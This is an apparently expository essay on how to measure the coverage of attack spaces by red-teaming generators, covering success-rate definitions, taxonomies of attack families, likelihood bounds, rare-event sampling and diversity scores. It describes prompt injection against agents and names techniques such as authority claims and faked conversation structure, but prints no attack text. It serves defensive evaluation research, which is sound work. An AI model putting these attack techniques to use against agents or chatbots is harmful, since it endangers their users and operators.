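# Measuring how much of an attack space a generative red-teaming model covers when no likelihood is available

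## What does it mean for an attack generator to cover an attack space?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a hostile party does. The US military used the term in the 1960s when modelling the Soviet Union's behaviour, and it later spread to computer security and then to AI development. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) quote the definition in a US presidential order, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and point out how much it leaves open. They compared six exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found no agreement on scope, the kind of attacker to imagine or what to publish afterwards. Some testers with little time kept returning to one area of risk because it was easy to get harmful outputs there, so harder areas may have gone untested.

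An attack generator is a model, or a system built on one, that produces inputs meant to make another model, the target, fail. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a language model (a model that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next) writes test questions, the target replies, and a classifier reads each question with its reply and marks the reply as harmful or harmless. The classifier is the judge of whether an attack succeeded, but a person or a short program can also fill this role. The target may instead be an image classifier, which is attacked with pictures, or an agent, a language model that reads mail and web pages and acts through software tools. The usual attack on an agent is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in the material the agent reads. Perez and colleagues wanted varied questions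 to "maximize test coverage", and they warned readers not to treat the method as an exhaustive search.

Generators are usually judged by their attack success rate (ASR), which papers define differently. Some divide successes by attempts. Others report the share of test scenarios or harmful goals for which at least one of several attempts works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two can differ. An attack that works once in a hundred tries will work at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^392, about 98%. In a published comparison, one method had 392 responses per goal to choose from and scored 89%, while its rival had one response per goal and scored 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no attack technique, to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, 50 times each at a very random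 setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a model failure.

The judge also makes errors. If a target fails on a share α of attempts, the expected measured ASR is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly marks as failures. Chouldechova and colleagues give a case in which two targets both fail half the time and the judge classifies about 80% of each target's outputs correctly. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts failures for the first target and undercounts them for the second.

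Even with a perfect judge and an agreed denominator, ASR would measure only how often the target fails. It would not distinguish a generator that found fifty ways of causing a failure from one that found a single way and used it fifty times.

### A generator finds only failures that it can produce

An early experiment with images illustrates the limits of a generator. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) attacked image classifiers with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN has two networks that are trained against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers, z, into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Their GAN was conditional, so the generator also took a label y, such as "the digit 7", and produced a matching image.

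An attack space is the set of inputs that make the target fail under a stated threat model. The threat model specifies who attacks, with what access and within what limits, and what counts as a failure. Song and colleagues defined an attack space for image classifiers. Let O be the set of images that look realistic to people, o(x) the label people give to image x, and f(x) the classifier's label. Their attack space is all x in O for which o(x) ≠ f(x). Most earlier work had allowed only tiny alterations of existing images, and those attacks form a small subset of this space.

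An attacker with an ideal generator, one that can produce every image in O, could in principle list every failure by running through all z and y and keeping the cases where the classifier's label differs from y. A real generator can produce only some of the images in O, so the search misses any failures among the rest, no matter how long it runs.

The search also misses failures inside the range. Song and colleagues started from a random z and adjusted it step by step to push the classifier towards a wrong label. They added a term that kept z close to its starting point, since otherwise the optimisation might end at the same image every time. This problem is generally called mode collapse, where a generator concentrates on a few kinds of output and omits others (a mode is a peak in a probability distribution). It also occurs outside GANs. Perez and colleagues had to add a penalty against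 it when they trained a language model to attack.

The method scored 88.8% against a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could fool it on at most 5.8% of images. The score counts only images that fooled the classifier, and is the share of them that crowd workers, by majority vote of five, recognised as the intended digit. Song and colleagues say that they did not break the guarantee, because their images were not small alterations of existing ones. A large attack space therefore remained open outside the guarantee, but the score does not measure how much of that space the GAN reached.

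An attack's ASR can fall even when its range grows. Song and colleagues tested a variant of their attack that let the search add a little adjustable noise to each generated image. The noise could be zero, so the variant could still produce every image the original could, as well as noisy ones. Its success rate rose from 84.2% to 91.6% on photographs of house numbers but fell from 91.1% to 86.7% on photographs of faces.

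In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) trained the GAN itself against the target instead of searching through its inputs. For one pairing, images of a 0 that the classifier should read as a 1, their generator produced no success within the time limit. The target may have had no such weakness, or the generator may have been unable to draw the images that would have exposed it, and the output would look the same either way. They also ran rounds in which the target trained on 80,000 generated attacks and the generator then trained afresh against the hardened target. After thirty rounds, the generator could still be retrained to fool the target. Dunn and colleagues infer that each retraining found kinds of attack that were new to the target. If so, every earlier batch of successful attacks had missed part of the attack space.

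### What a coverage figure depends on

Coverage is the share of the attack space that a generator reaches. For text, a plain count of inputs is useless, since moving a comma makes a new one. Evaluators therefore sort attacks into families, groups of attacks that work in the same way whatever their wording, and ask which families the generator reaches. With n families the calculation is

coverage = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

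where rᵢ is 1 if at least one attack from family i succeeds and 0 otherwise, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The formula is trivial, and everything difficult sits in its ingredients.

An attacker's measured coverage depends on how finely the attack space is divided into families. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) sorts prompt injections into six classes, which are divided into 34 techniques and then 132 sub-techniques. One attacker tested in the paper, Climbing the Hill, was trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward for success. Its successful attacks spanned all six classes, 21 techniques and 38 sub-techniques, so its coverage is 100% by class, 62% by technique and 29% by sub-technique.

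Where no taxonomy exists, evaluators often use embeddings instead. An embedding is a vector that a trained encoder assigns to an input so that similar inputs lie close together. A family of attacks is then a cluster of nearby points. The clusters depend on what the encoder treats as similar, and it may group attacks by subject rather than by the trick they use. Damianakis and Psounis mask the harmful goal in each text before embedding it, which keeps at least the subject out of the comparison.

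Choosing the weights means deciding what matters. Suppose the space has two families of attack, and one accounts for 95 of every 100 attacks that real users try. A generator that reaches only this family covers half the space if the families are weighted equally and 95% if they are weighted by frequency. Weighting by severity could give a third figure. Perez and colleagues note that a failure seen only a few times in testing may be common once the system is in use, so the generator's own output can't supply the weights.

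The threat model determines the size of the attack space. Song and colleagues admitted only realistic images, while Dunn and colleagues admitted any image with a recognisable subject, realistic or not. The same batch of images would therefore make up a smaller share of the second space than of the first.

The attempt budget matters just as much, because rᵢ records whether any attack in a family has worked *so far*. In *AutoPI*, the widest search had succeeded with 24 of the 34 techniques after 100 attempts per scenario and with 31 after 529. Longer runs also give the judge more chances to err, which affects coverage more than ASR because a single false positive is enough to count a family as covered. If the judge's false-positive rate is 1%, a hundred failed attempts in a family that never works will produce at least one apparent success with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. A coverage figure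 is therefore hard to interpret without the attempt budget and the judge's error rate.

### Goals, techniques and probability mass

Three quantities go by the name of coverage, and a generator can do well on one and badly on another.

Goal coverage is the share of harmful goals for which at least one attack succeeds, whatever technique it uses. An ASR that credits a goal after any success is the same quantity. Technique coverage is the share of attack families in a taxonomy with at least one successful attack. *AutoPI* shows that a method can score higher on one measure and lower on the other. It compares two methods on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel and office tasks. With equal compute, Climbing the Hill broke 84.1% of the scenarios and the taxonomy-guided search of Damianakis and Psounis broke 42.9%. But Climbing the Hill succeeded with only 21 of 34 techniques,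 compared with 31 for the taxonomy-guided search, even though these counts come from longer runs in which Climbing the Hill had more attempts than equal compute would have allowed. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes contained a claim to authority.

Coverage of probability mass is the share of total probability, under some distribution over attacks, that falls in the regions the generator reaches. The distribution might be, for instance, that of the attacks real adversaries send. This is the natural measure for estimating how often a deployed system will meet attacks that testing missed. It is also the hardest to obtain, because most generators provide no usable probability for a kind of attack, and nobody has a complete record of what adversaries do.

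Published work seldom distinguishes between these. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots against 14 written policies, each describing a category of unsafe content. It counts a policy as covered when more than 10% of the prompts generated for it succeed, and defines coverage as the share of policies covered. This amounts to goal coverage with a high threshold, so a generator that broke every policy in many different ways, but only 5% of the time, would score zero. Hu and colleagues write "coverage/ASR" as if coverage and attack success rate were one quantity, and note that a single very effective strategy could maximise it. They measure diversity separately, as the average number of distinct topics (clusters of embeddings) among up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy.

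Their results support the remark. Before any training against the target, their generator covered 64.3% of the policies, with an average ASR of 21.1% and a diversity of 196.1. After training on a uniform sample of its own successes, it covered 92.9%, with an ASR of 56.2%, but diversity fell to 181.9. Using the range of attacks found as the measure of coverage would therefore wrongly suggest that coverage had fallen. When Hu and colleagues removed near-duplicates from a larger pool of training examples, diversity rose to 346.4 and coverage was 85.9%.

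Other papers define coverage differently. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) counts distinct combinations of a consequence (say, an unauthorised email), an injection method and the place where the injected text sits, because a high ASR may come from exploiting the same weakness repeatedly. The system invents new consequences and methods as it runs, so the number of possible combinations has no fixed limit, and the result is a count rather than a share. Damianakis and Psounis report that a version of the system that only refined known weaknesses had a higher ASR than one that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

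*AutoRedClaw* (2026) measures coverage by counting filled cells in a fixed grid of nine risk categories by twelve attack strategies. Its first 500 successes filled more than 95 of the 108 cells for attacks through the agent's internal state, and more than 65 for attacks through its surroundings. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories a run activates. A run with one success in each category would get a perfect score on this measure but could leave *AutoRedClaw*'s grid almost empty.

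### Why gaps make a target look safer

The case for caring about techniques rests on a short piece of reasoning that Damianakis and Psounis put as a formula. Call R(c) the survival of a target against class c: the share of scenarios in which it holds out against the best attacker who may use only attacks of that class. Let C be all the classes and S the ones that a test tries. Then

min of R(c) over S ≥ min of R(c) over C

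because the lowest value in part of a list cannot lie below the lowest value in the whole list. A test that tries only some families reports the weakest point among those. If the weakest family of all is in the test, the figure is right; if it is missing, the target looks stronger than it is. The error never runs in the other direction.

Two further gaps have the same effect. First, R(c) assumes the best possible attacker within the class, and real attackers fall short. Damianakis and Psounis cite figures for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. When the attacker was restricted to one technique, faking the conversation's structure, the model survived in only 36%. An ideal attacker would never do better with fewer options, so the general attacker must have underused that technique. Second, an adversary can switch classes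 from one scenario to the next. If one class breaks the first two of four scenarios and another breaks the last two, survival is 50% against each class but zero against an adversary who can use both.

Poor coverage also harms training, since developers reuse successful attacks to harden the next model. Damianakis and Psounis report one case in which training on generated attacks that clustered around two templates *raised* the success rate of an unseen attack family from 25.7% to 30.7%.

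This assumes an adversary who looks for the weakest point. A developer who mainly worries about ordinary users stumbling into failures needs a minimum over families less than an average over what people actually type, which depends on probability mass. Hu and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They would prioritize coverage as they define it for discovering risks, diversity for safety training, and similarity to real user input for estimating failure rates in a live product.

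### The ten-family example

The following invented example provides common data for comparing measures. Suppose a target's attack space divides into ten equally important families. A reference set, which is a collection of known attacks to compare with a generator's output, contains ten attacks from each family, 100 in total. Three generators, A, B and C, have each produced 100 successful attacks.

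Generator A uses only three of the ten families, but its wording varies a great deal. Generator B spreads its attacks evenly over all ten families but writes them all in the same template. Generator C has 91 attacks in one family and one in each of the other nine.

| Family | Reference set | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 34 | 10 | 91 |
| 2 | 10 | 33 | 10 | 1 |
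| 3 | 10 | 33 | 10 | 1 |
| 4 to 10, each | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

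## Why is there usually no likelihood to use, and what would one show?

The counts in the ten-family table describe only what each generator happened to produce in one batch. If a probability were available for every possible attack, an evaluator could instead compute how probable each of the 100 reference attacks is under generator A, B or C, even if the generator hasn't produced it. The probability that a generative model assigns to a given output, or the probability density for continuous data such as images, is called the likelihood. Most attack generators don't provide it. Language models provide it for single texts but not for families of attack.

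### What each type of generator provides

A GAN turns a random vector z into an output x = G(z), but it is difficult to work back from an image to its probability. Suppose z has 50 numbers and the image has 784 pixels. The possible outputs then form a sheet of at most 50 dimensions in a 784-dimensional space. Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) point out in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* that the density at any point can then only be infinite or zero. A real image almost never lies exactly on the sheet, so its density is zero even if the GAN can produce an image that looks identical to it. Statisticians call a generator that yields samples but no density an implicit model.

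A variational autoencoder (VAE) also starts from a random z, but its decoder returns a probability distribution over images, p(x|z), in place of a single image. Every x then has a proper density, p(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x|z) dz. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural decoder, because it runs over all possible z. VAEs therefore have a second network, the encoder, which looks at x and proposes a distribution q(z|x) of values that could have produced it. The proposals give a lower bound on the likelihood, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

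log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

E is the average over z drawn from q(z|x). KL(a ‖ b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(a/b) under a. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as b assigns less probability to samples from a. The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds x well, and the second subtracts a penalty if doing so requires unusual values of z.

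Drawing K proposals and averaging them inside the logarithm gives a tighter limit, the importance-weighted bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log (1/K) Σₖ p(x, zₖ) / q(zₖ|x)]

With K = 1 this is the ELBO. Even with 200,000 proposals per image, Wu and colleagues found the bound at least 165 nats too low for one VAE and 219 for another. (A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.) A high bound therefore shows that a VAE covers a known attack, but a low one may only mean that the encoder proposed the wrong values of z.

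Language models are the exception, because they compute the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The log-probability of a text is the sum of these terms:

log p(x) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎)

The probability p(x) of a single text x is exact if the evaluator uses the same sampling settings as the attacker. But coverage concerns families of texts, and the probability of a family F is P(F) = Σ p(x) over every text x in F. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens, so nobody can list the ones that belong to F.

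The probability of a single text is a poor guide to the total probability of its family. Suppose one family has 10^30 possible wordings, each with probability 10^−31, and another consists of one fixed phrase with probability 10^−6. The phrase is 10^25 times as probable as any single wording in the first family. Yet the generator uses the first family in 10% of its attempts and the second in one attempt per million.

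Keeping only the successful attacks changes the distribution again. If s(x) is the probability that the target fails on x, the successes follow p(x)s(x)/Z, where Z = Σ p(x)s(x) over all texts. Nobody can compute Z exactly, but the measured ASR per attempt estimates it, because Z is the expected share of attempts that succeed. Finding s(x) requires sending x to the target, several times if the target's replies vary. GFlowNet attackers learn to sample texts in proportion to a reward, and the distribution they aim for also has an unknown normalizing constant.

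Search systems usually give no likelihood. A model proposes an attack, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the system uses the score to choose which attack to rewrite next. Computing the probability of the final text would require summing over every sequence of proposals, replies and scores that could have led to it. If the model is available only through a commercial interface that returns just text, even the probability of a single proposal is unavailable.

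### What held-out likelihood would show

If the likelihood were available, the standard test would average −log q(x) over examples that the generator never saw in training, where q(x) is the generator's probability for x. If the examples come from a distribution p*, this average equals KL(p* ‖ q) plus a constant that is the same for every generator.

The ten-family example shows how the test treats omissions, if the shares in the table stand for true probabilities. The reference set gives each family a probability of 0.1. Generator B does the same, so its divergence is 0. Generator C gives nine families a tenth of the reference probability, which is a penalty of log 10, or 2.3 nats, on 90% of the reference attacks. Its higher probability on family 1 offsets a little of this, so its divergence is 1.85 nats. Generator A gives seven families zero probability, and since log 0 is minus infinity,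 its divergence is infinite.

B's score is perfect only when we look at families alone. Its likelihood on whole texts would be very low, because B writes every attack in one template and would give almost no probability to the reference attacks, which are worded differently.

*Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues, 2019) explains why likelihood detects omissions that other criteria miss. Likelihood training averages over the real data, so the average always includes the kinds of example that the model neglects. A GAN's generator learns from an average over its own samples, so a kind of image it never produces can't affect that average. Attack success rate (ASR) has the same weakness because it is also an average over the generator's own output.

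The heavy penalty also makes the result unstable. If A really uses each of the seven missing families once in a thousand attempts, its divergence is 2.86 nats, but if it uses each once in a million, the divergence is 7.70 nats. A batch of 100 attempts isn't enough to tell which rate is right, because even at the higher rate about half of all batches would contain none of the seven families.

*A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is general. No procedure can reliably tell from a finite sample which of two models has the lower KL divergence from the truth, even approximately, and even if the evaluator knows both models' exact probabilities. The proof uses two models that are identical except that the probabilities of two rare outputs are swapped. If the outputs are rare enough, a sample of any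 fixed size will probably contain neither, yet the divergence between the models can be arbitrarily large.

The results of yes/no tests such as "does this attack belong to family 4?" are much easier to estimate than a divergence. Aiyer and colleagues show that the difference between a model and the truth on a bounded test can be estimated to within any error ε, with a sample size that grows as 1/ε². This favours counting families over computing a divergence. It helps less with rare families, because an estimate accurate to one percentage point can't distinguish a probability of 0.1% from zero.

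A less strict alternative is the coverage profile, from *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025). For a chosen number N, it is the share of reference outputs to which the model gives at most 1/N of their reference probability, so lower is better. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for finding a good output by drawing about N samples and keeping the best, so the profile measures coverage for a given attempt budget. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the output, but the coverage profile did not.

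In the ten-family example, the profile for A is 70% at any N, because no number of attempts will produce a family to which A gives probability zero. For C it is 90% at N = 10 and 0% at N = 11, because C gives nine families exactly a tenth of their reference probability. Aiyer and colleagues prove that such jumps make it impossible to evaluate the profile reliably from samples without assuming that the ratios are not close to N. Evaluating the profile also requires the reference probability of each output, which is unknown for real attacks.

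### A good likelihood does not mean good attacks

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give a short argument that likelihood and the quality of samples can come apart. Take an excellent model p and a useless model q that produces noise, and build a mixture that uses p for 1% of its outputs and q for the other 99%. Then

log[0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)] ≥ log[0.01 p(x)] = log p(x) − log 100

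Mixing a model with 99% noise lowers its log-likelihood on any example by at most log 100, about 4.61 nats. The log-likelihoods of different models on 32 by 32 colour images can differ by thousands of nats, so nobody would notice the loss. Suppose an attack generator has an average log-likelihood of −300 on the reference attacks and succeeds in half its attempts. Adding 99% noise would lower the average log-likelihood to −304.6 at worst, but the success rate would fall to about 0.5%.

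Conversely, a table of stored training images yields perfect pictures but has a very poor likelihood on new images. A generator that replays a list of known jailbreaks could likewise have a high ASR but give no probability to anything outside the list.

Theis and colleagues then combine the two cases by replacing the noise with copies of training examples. The mixture produces convincing images 99% of the time, and its log-likelihood again falls by at most 4.61 nats. In red teaming, this would be a generator that repeats one old attack in 99 of 100 attempts and draws from a wide range of attacks in the remaining one. Its held-out likelihood would be excellent. That isn't exactly wrong, since a hundred times as many attempts would produce the whole range, but a team that runs a few hundred attempts would see little except the old attack. Held-out likelihood is better evidence of what a generator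 could produce over very many attempts than of what it usually produces.

Likelihood is also a poor measure of the balance between families. Wu and colleagues counted 37 ones and a single two among 100 samples from a GAN trained on handwritten digits. They calculate that getting the share of each digit wrong by a factor of ten would lower the log-likelihood by at most 2.3 nats. The GAN scored 364 nats below a comparable VAE, so almost all of that gap must have had another cause. For text attacks too, the probabilities of individual words could easily outweigh the effect of a serious imbalance between techniques.

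Likelihood also doesn't distinguish new working attacks from gibberish. Lucas and colleagues note that it measures how much probability leaves the known data, not where that probability goes. If an attack generator moves probability away from the reference set, its likelihood falls equally whether it is producing gibberish or a family of working attacks that nobody has recorded.

### Density estimates as substitutes

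For GANs, researchers long made do with kernel density estimates, also called Parzen windows. The evaluator draws K samples x₁ to x_K from the generator and centres a small bell curve of width σ on each. The estimated density at a point x is the average height of the curves there:

p̂(x) = (1/K) Σₖ N(x; xₖ, σ²I)

This works well in one or two dimensions. But if ten curves are enough to span one axis, a grid needs 10^36 curves to fill 36 dimensions. With fewer samples, the evaluator must choose between a small σ, which leaves most real examples in the gaps, and a large σ, which spreads probability over regions the generator never reaches. A large σ would hide the omissions that a coverage measure should find.

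Theis and colleagues tested the method on image patches of 6 by 6 pixels, using a model whose true likelihood they knew. Even with very many samples, the estimate stayed far from the true value. The method also ranked models wrongly on handwritten digits. Real training images scored 243 nats, while a crude model that only repeats 10,000 cluster centres (averages of similar images) scored 313, even though its true log-likelihood is minus infinity. A generator that produced a few thousand typical attacks could presumably outscore a sample of real attacks in the same way.

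Wu and colleagues replaced the kernel estimate with annealed importance sampling. A kernel estimate draws z at random and relies on some G(z) landing near the image x. Annealed importance sampling moves z towards values that could have produced x, through a series of distributions p(z)p(x|z)^β in which β rises from 0 to 1. At each stage a random walk adjusts z, and a running weight records how the distribution has changed. The average of the final weights is an unbiased estimate of p(x).

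They ran 10,000 stages per image and checked the accuracy on images the models had generated. They knew the true z for these images, so they could also run the procedure backwards to get an upper bound. The two bounds were about 10 nats apart for the larger GAN and less than 2 nats apart for the other five models.

| Average log-likelihood on new digits, in nats | Annealed importance sampling | Kernel estimate |
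|---|---|---|
| VAE, 50 random inputs | 991 | 351 |
| VAE, 10 random inputs | 705 | 409 |
| GAN, 50 random inputs | 627 | 300 |
| GAN, 10 random inputs | 329 | 260 |

Even with a million samples per model, the kernel estimate placed the smaller VAE above the larger one. In the more accurate figures, the larger GAN scored 648 on its training images and 627 on new ones, a much smaller gap than the larger VAE's 1,299 and 991. This contradicts the common suspicion that GANs merely memorise their training images.

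The most useful result for measuring coverage was a by-product of the procedure, which finds the values of z that best explain a given image. When Wu and colleagues fed these values back into the generators, the VAEs reproduced nearly every digit, but the GANs failed on some, including digits from their own training data. An evaluator could run the same check on a GAN that attacks image classifiers by searching for a z that reproduces each known attack and counting the failures.

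These likelihoods depend on an assumption about noise. A GAN has no p(x|z), so Wu and colleagues added Gaussian noise of equal strength to every pixel and measured the likelihood of the GAN plus the noise. They gave the VAEs the same kind of noise for a fair comparison. A VAE that learned the noise level for each pixel reached at least 2,200 nats on the same data, more than twice the best figure in the table. The absolute numbers therefore mean little, but they tested whether the noise model could explain the gap between VAEs and GANs and concluded that it could not.

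*Flow-GAN* (Grover, Dhar and Ermon, 2017) removed the assumption by building the generator entirely from invertible layers. Each image x then comes from exactly one z, and its log-likelihood is log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|, where the second term accounts for how much the network stretches or squeezes space around that point. Invertibility limits which layers can be used and requires z to have as many numbers as the image has pixel values.

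Because the likelihood is exact, Grover and colleagues could train one architecture in three ways and compare the results on small colour photographs. They report the negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension (lower is better) and the Inception score (higher is better), which uses a classifier to rate how recognisable and varied the images are.

| Training | Exact negative log-likelihood | Kernel estimate of it | Inception score |
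|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 3.54 | 7.82 | 2.92 |
| Adversarial, as in a GAN | 8.53 | 8.28 | 5.76 |
| Both combined | 4.21 | 7.79 | 3.90 |

During adversarial training, the likelihood got steadily worse while the pictures improved. No noise was added, so the poor likelihoods of GANs are at least partly a real effect of how people train them. The kernel estimates hid most of the difference and ranked the combined model first. By 2021, the two most common measures for GANs were the Inception score and a comparison of image embeddings, neither of which needs a likelihood (Borji, 2021, *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*).

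None of this transfers easily to text. Wu and colleagues' sampler needs a continuous z to move through, and *Flow-GAN* needs an invertible generator. A kernel estimate on text embeddings needs only samples, but embeddings commonly have hundreds of dimensions, and the result would be a density of embeddings, not of texts. Lucas and colleagues point out, for images, that a density over vectors gives no valid likelihood over inputs if the encoder can send two different inputs to the same vector. Nearest-neighbour measures use the same embedding distances but are not meant as density estimates.

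Recent work on embeddings and internal activations estimates the probability that a model fails, rather than the share of a generator's output that belongs to a given attack family. *SCARCE* (2026) uses the internal states of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to estimate how often a chatbot will break its policy per turn of conversation if a given fraction of its users are hostile. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) fits a distribution to a model's activations and moves through it in stages towards the rare event, which avoids computing the probability of any input. The accuracy of its estimates depends on how closely the fitted distribution matches the real activations.

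### Estimating the probability of a family by sampling

Without a likelihood, an evaluator can still estimate each family's share of a model's attacks by drawing n attacks, sorting them into families and dividing each count by n. This works for GANs, closed models and open language models. It also works for search systems if n counts independent runs, because attacks within a run build on one another.

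The number of draws needed to find a family depends on how rare it is. A family of probability p appears at least once in n draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For small p, a 95% chance of seeing it requires about 3/p draws, and estimating p requires far more.

| Probability of the family | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it | Draws for a standard error of 10% of p |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 900 |
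| 1% | 299 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99,900 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 100 million |

For the same reason, a family that never appears in n draws may still have a probability of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Any one of the families that Generator A's batch of 100 seems to lack could therefore have a probability of 3%. Generator C's batch was lucky to contain all nine of its small families. If each has a true probability of 1%, a new batch of 100 would contain between five and six of them on average, and all nine less than 2% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing all nine would require a little over 500 draws. These calculations apply to families that someone has already named. Missing mass, the probability of meeting a kind not yet seen, needs different estimators.

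Classification errors matter more as families get rarer. If the classifier wrongly assigns 0.5% of other attacks to a family whose true share is 0.1%, the measured share will be about 0.6%, and most of the attacks counted will belong to other families.

When plain sampling is too expensive, importance sampling can help. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use it to estimate how often random inputs make a model produce a particular rare token. Applied to an attack family, the method draws from a second distribution r that produces the family more often and corrects for the difference:

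P(F) = average over x drawn from r of [p(x)/r(x)] × 1(x is in F)

The last factor is 1 if the attack belongs to the family and 0 otherwise. The second distribution could be the same language model with a prompt that asks for the technique by name. The exact probability of a text is useful here because the correction needs both p(x) and r(x). The estimate is right on average, but if the prompted model words its attacks differently from the unprompted one, most runs will give too low a value.

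Wu and Hilton tested their methods on transformers of one, two and four layers, tiny by current standards. They first drew more than four billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which lay between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and then allowed each method about 65,000 model calls. Importance sampling did best, followed by methods that extrapolate from the model's activations, and both beat plain sampling. The inputs were much simpler than real attacks, since each token was drawn independently of the others. Wu and Hilton also point out that importance sampling has to find examples of the rare event, and will probably return zero if it doesn't.

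Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model, without a second distribution. Their method regularly shifts effort towards unfinished texts that look likely to end in the rare event, judging by the model's internal representations. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, in both small and large models. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe the field as "still in its infancy".

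## What do diversity scores measure, and can a generator inflate them?

To estimate a family's share by sampling, someone must name the family and sort attacks into it. Many red-teaming papers instead report a diversity score, which is computed from the generated attacks alone and measures how much they differ from one another. These scores need no likelihood, taxonomy or reference set, so an evaluator can apply them to any generator that produces samples. What they measure depends on how the evaluator defines the difference between two attacks.

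### Scores based on words

The simplest score counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

A batch in which no run of n words recurs scores 1. Long texts tend to score lower than short ones, because writers draw on a limited vocabulary and new words become rarer as a text goes on. For this reason, *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) cuts all texts to a fixed length before comparing them. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) does the same with news summaries and concludes that scores aren't meaningfully comparable when lengths differ, though it calls truncation impractical for leaderboards. Truncation could also remove the part that makes an attack work, since that part may come at the end. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) instead reports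 its diversity measure, ADR, both before and after adjusting for length.

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) also uses a corrected score, which replaces the total in the denominator with the number of different n-grams that random draws would produce:

EAD-n = number of different n-grams / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^G])

G is the total number of n-grams in the batch, and V is the number of possible n-grams, the vocabulary size to the power n. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a batch of 10,000 words, random draws would produce about 9,060 different words, so the correction has some effect. For pairs of words, V is 2.5 billion, so random draws would almost never repeat a pair and the corrected score is practically the same as distinct-2. The correction therefore has little effect except on single words.

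Red-teaming papers more often report Self-BLEU, which comes from *Texygen* (2018), a platform for comparing text generators. BLEU is a score for machine translation. It measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts, takes the geometric mean over n-grams of length one up to a chosen maximum, and penalises very short texts. Self-BLEU treats each generated text in turn as the translation and all the others as references, as *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) writes out:

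Self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) Σ BLEU(x, S without x), summed over every x in S

A lower value means less overlap and so more diversity.

The value means little without the settings behind it. In *Texygen*, the same language model scored 0.916 with n-grams of up to two words and 0.408 with n-grams of up to five. The size of the batch matters too, because a larger batch gives each text more chances to find a match. *On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation* (2020) works this out for texts of a single word. If text i has probability Qᵢ and the batch has m texts, the expected Self-BLEU is

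Σ Qᵢ × [1 − (1 − Qᵢ)^(m−1)]

For a generator with ten equally likely texts, this rises from 0.61 in a batch of 10 to more than 0.999 in a batch of 100, although the generator hasn't changed. Papers don't always make the batch size clear. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) reports that it was unclear how many sentences *Texygen* had used, and uses 1,000 for its own results.

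### Scores based on embeddings

Rewording an attack lowers its n-gram overlap with the original even if the trick is the same. Many evaluators therefore compare embeddings, most often by the mean pairwise cosine distance:

D = average over all pairs i, j of [1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

Here eᵢ is the embedding of attack i, and the cosine is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

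The evaluator must choose which pairs of attempts to compare. *CoFiBreak* (2026), which trains an attacker to jailbreak chatbots over several turns, distinguishes two comparisons. Comparing attempts at the same harmful goal shows whether the attacker varies its approach to that goal. Comparing attempts across goals shows whether it reuses one script for the whole benchmark. However, differences between the goals also increase the distance between embeddings, so an attacker that inserted 520 different goals into one template would look diverse. Before comparing across goals, *CoFiBreak* therefore removes the embedding directions that encode the goal.

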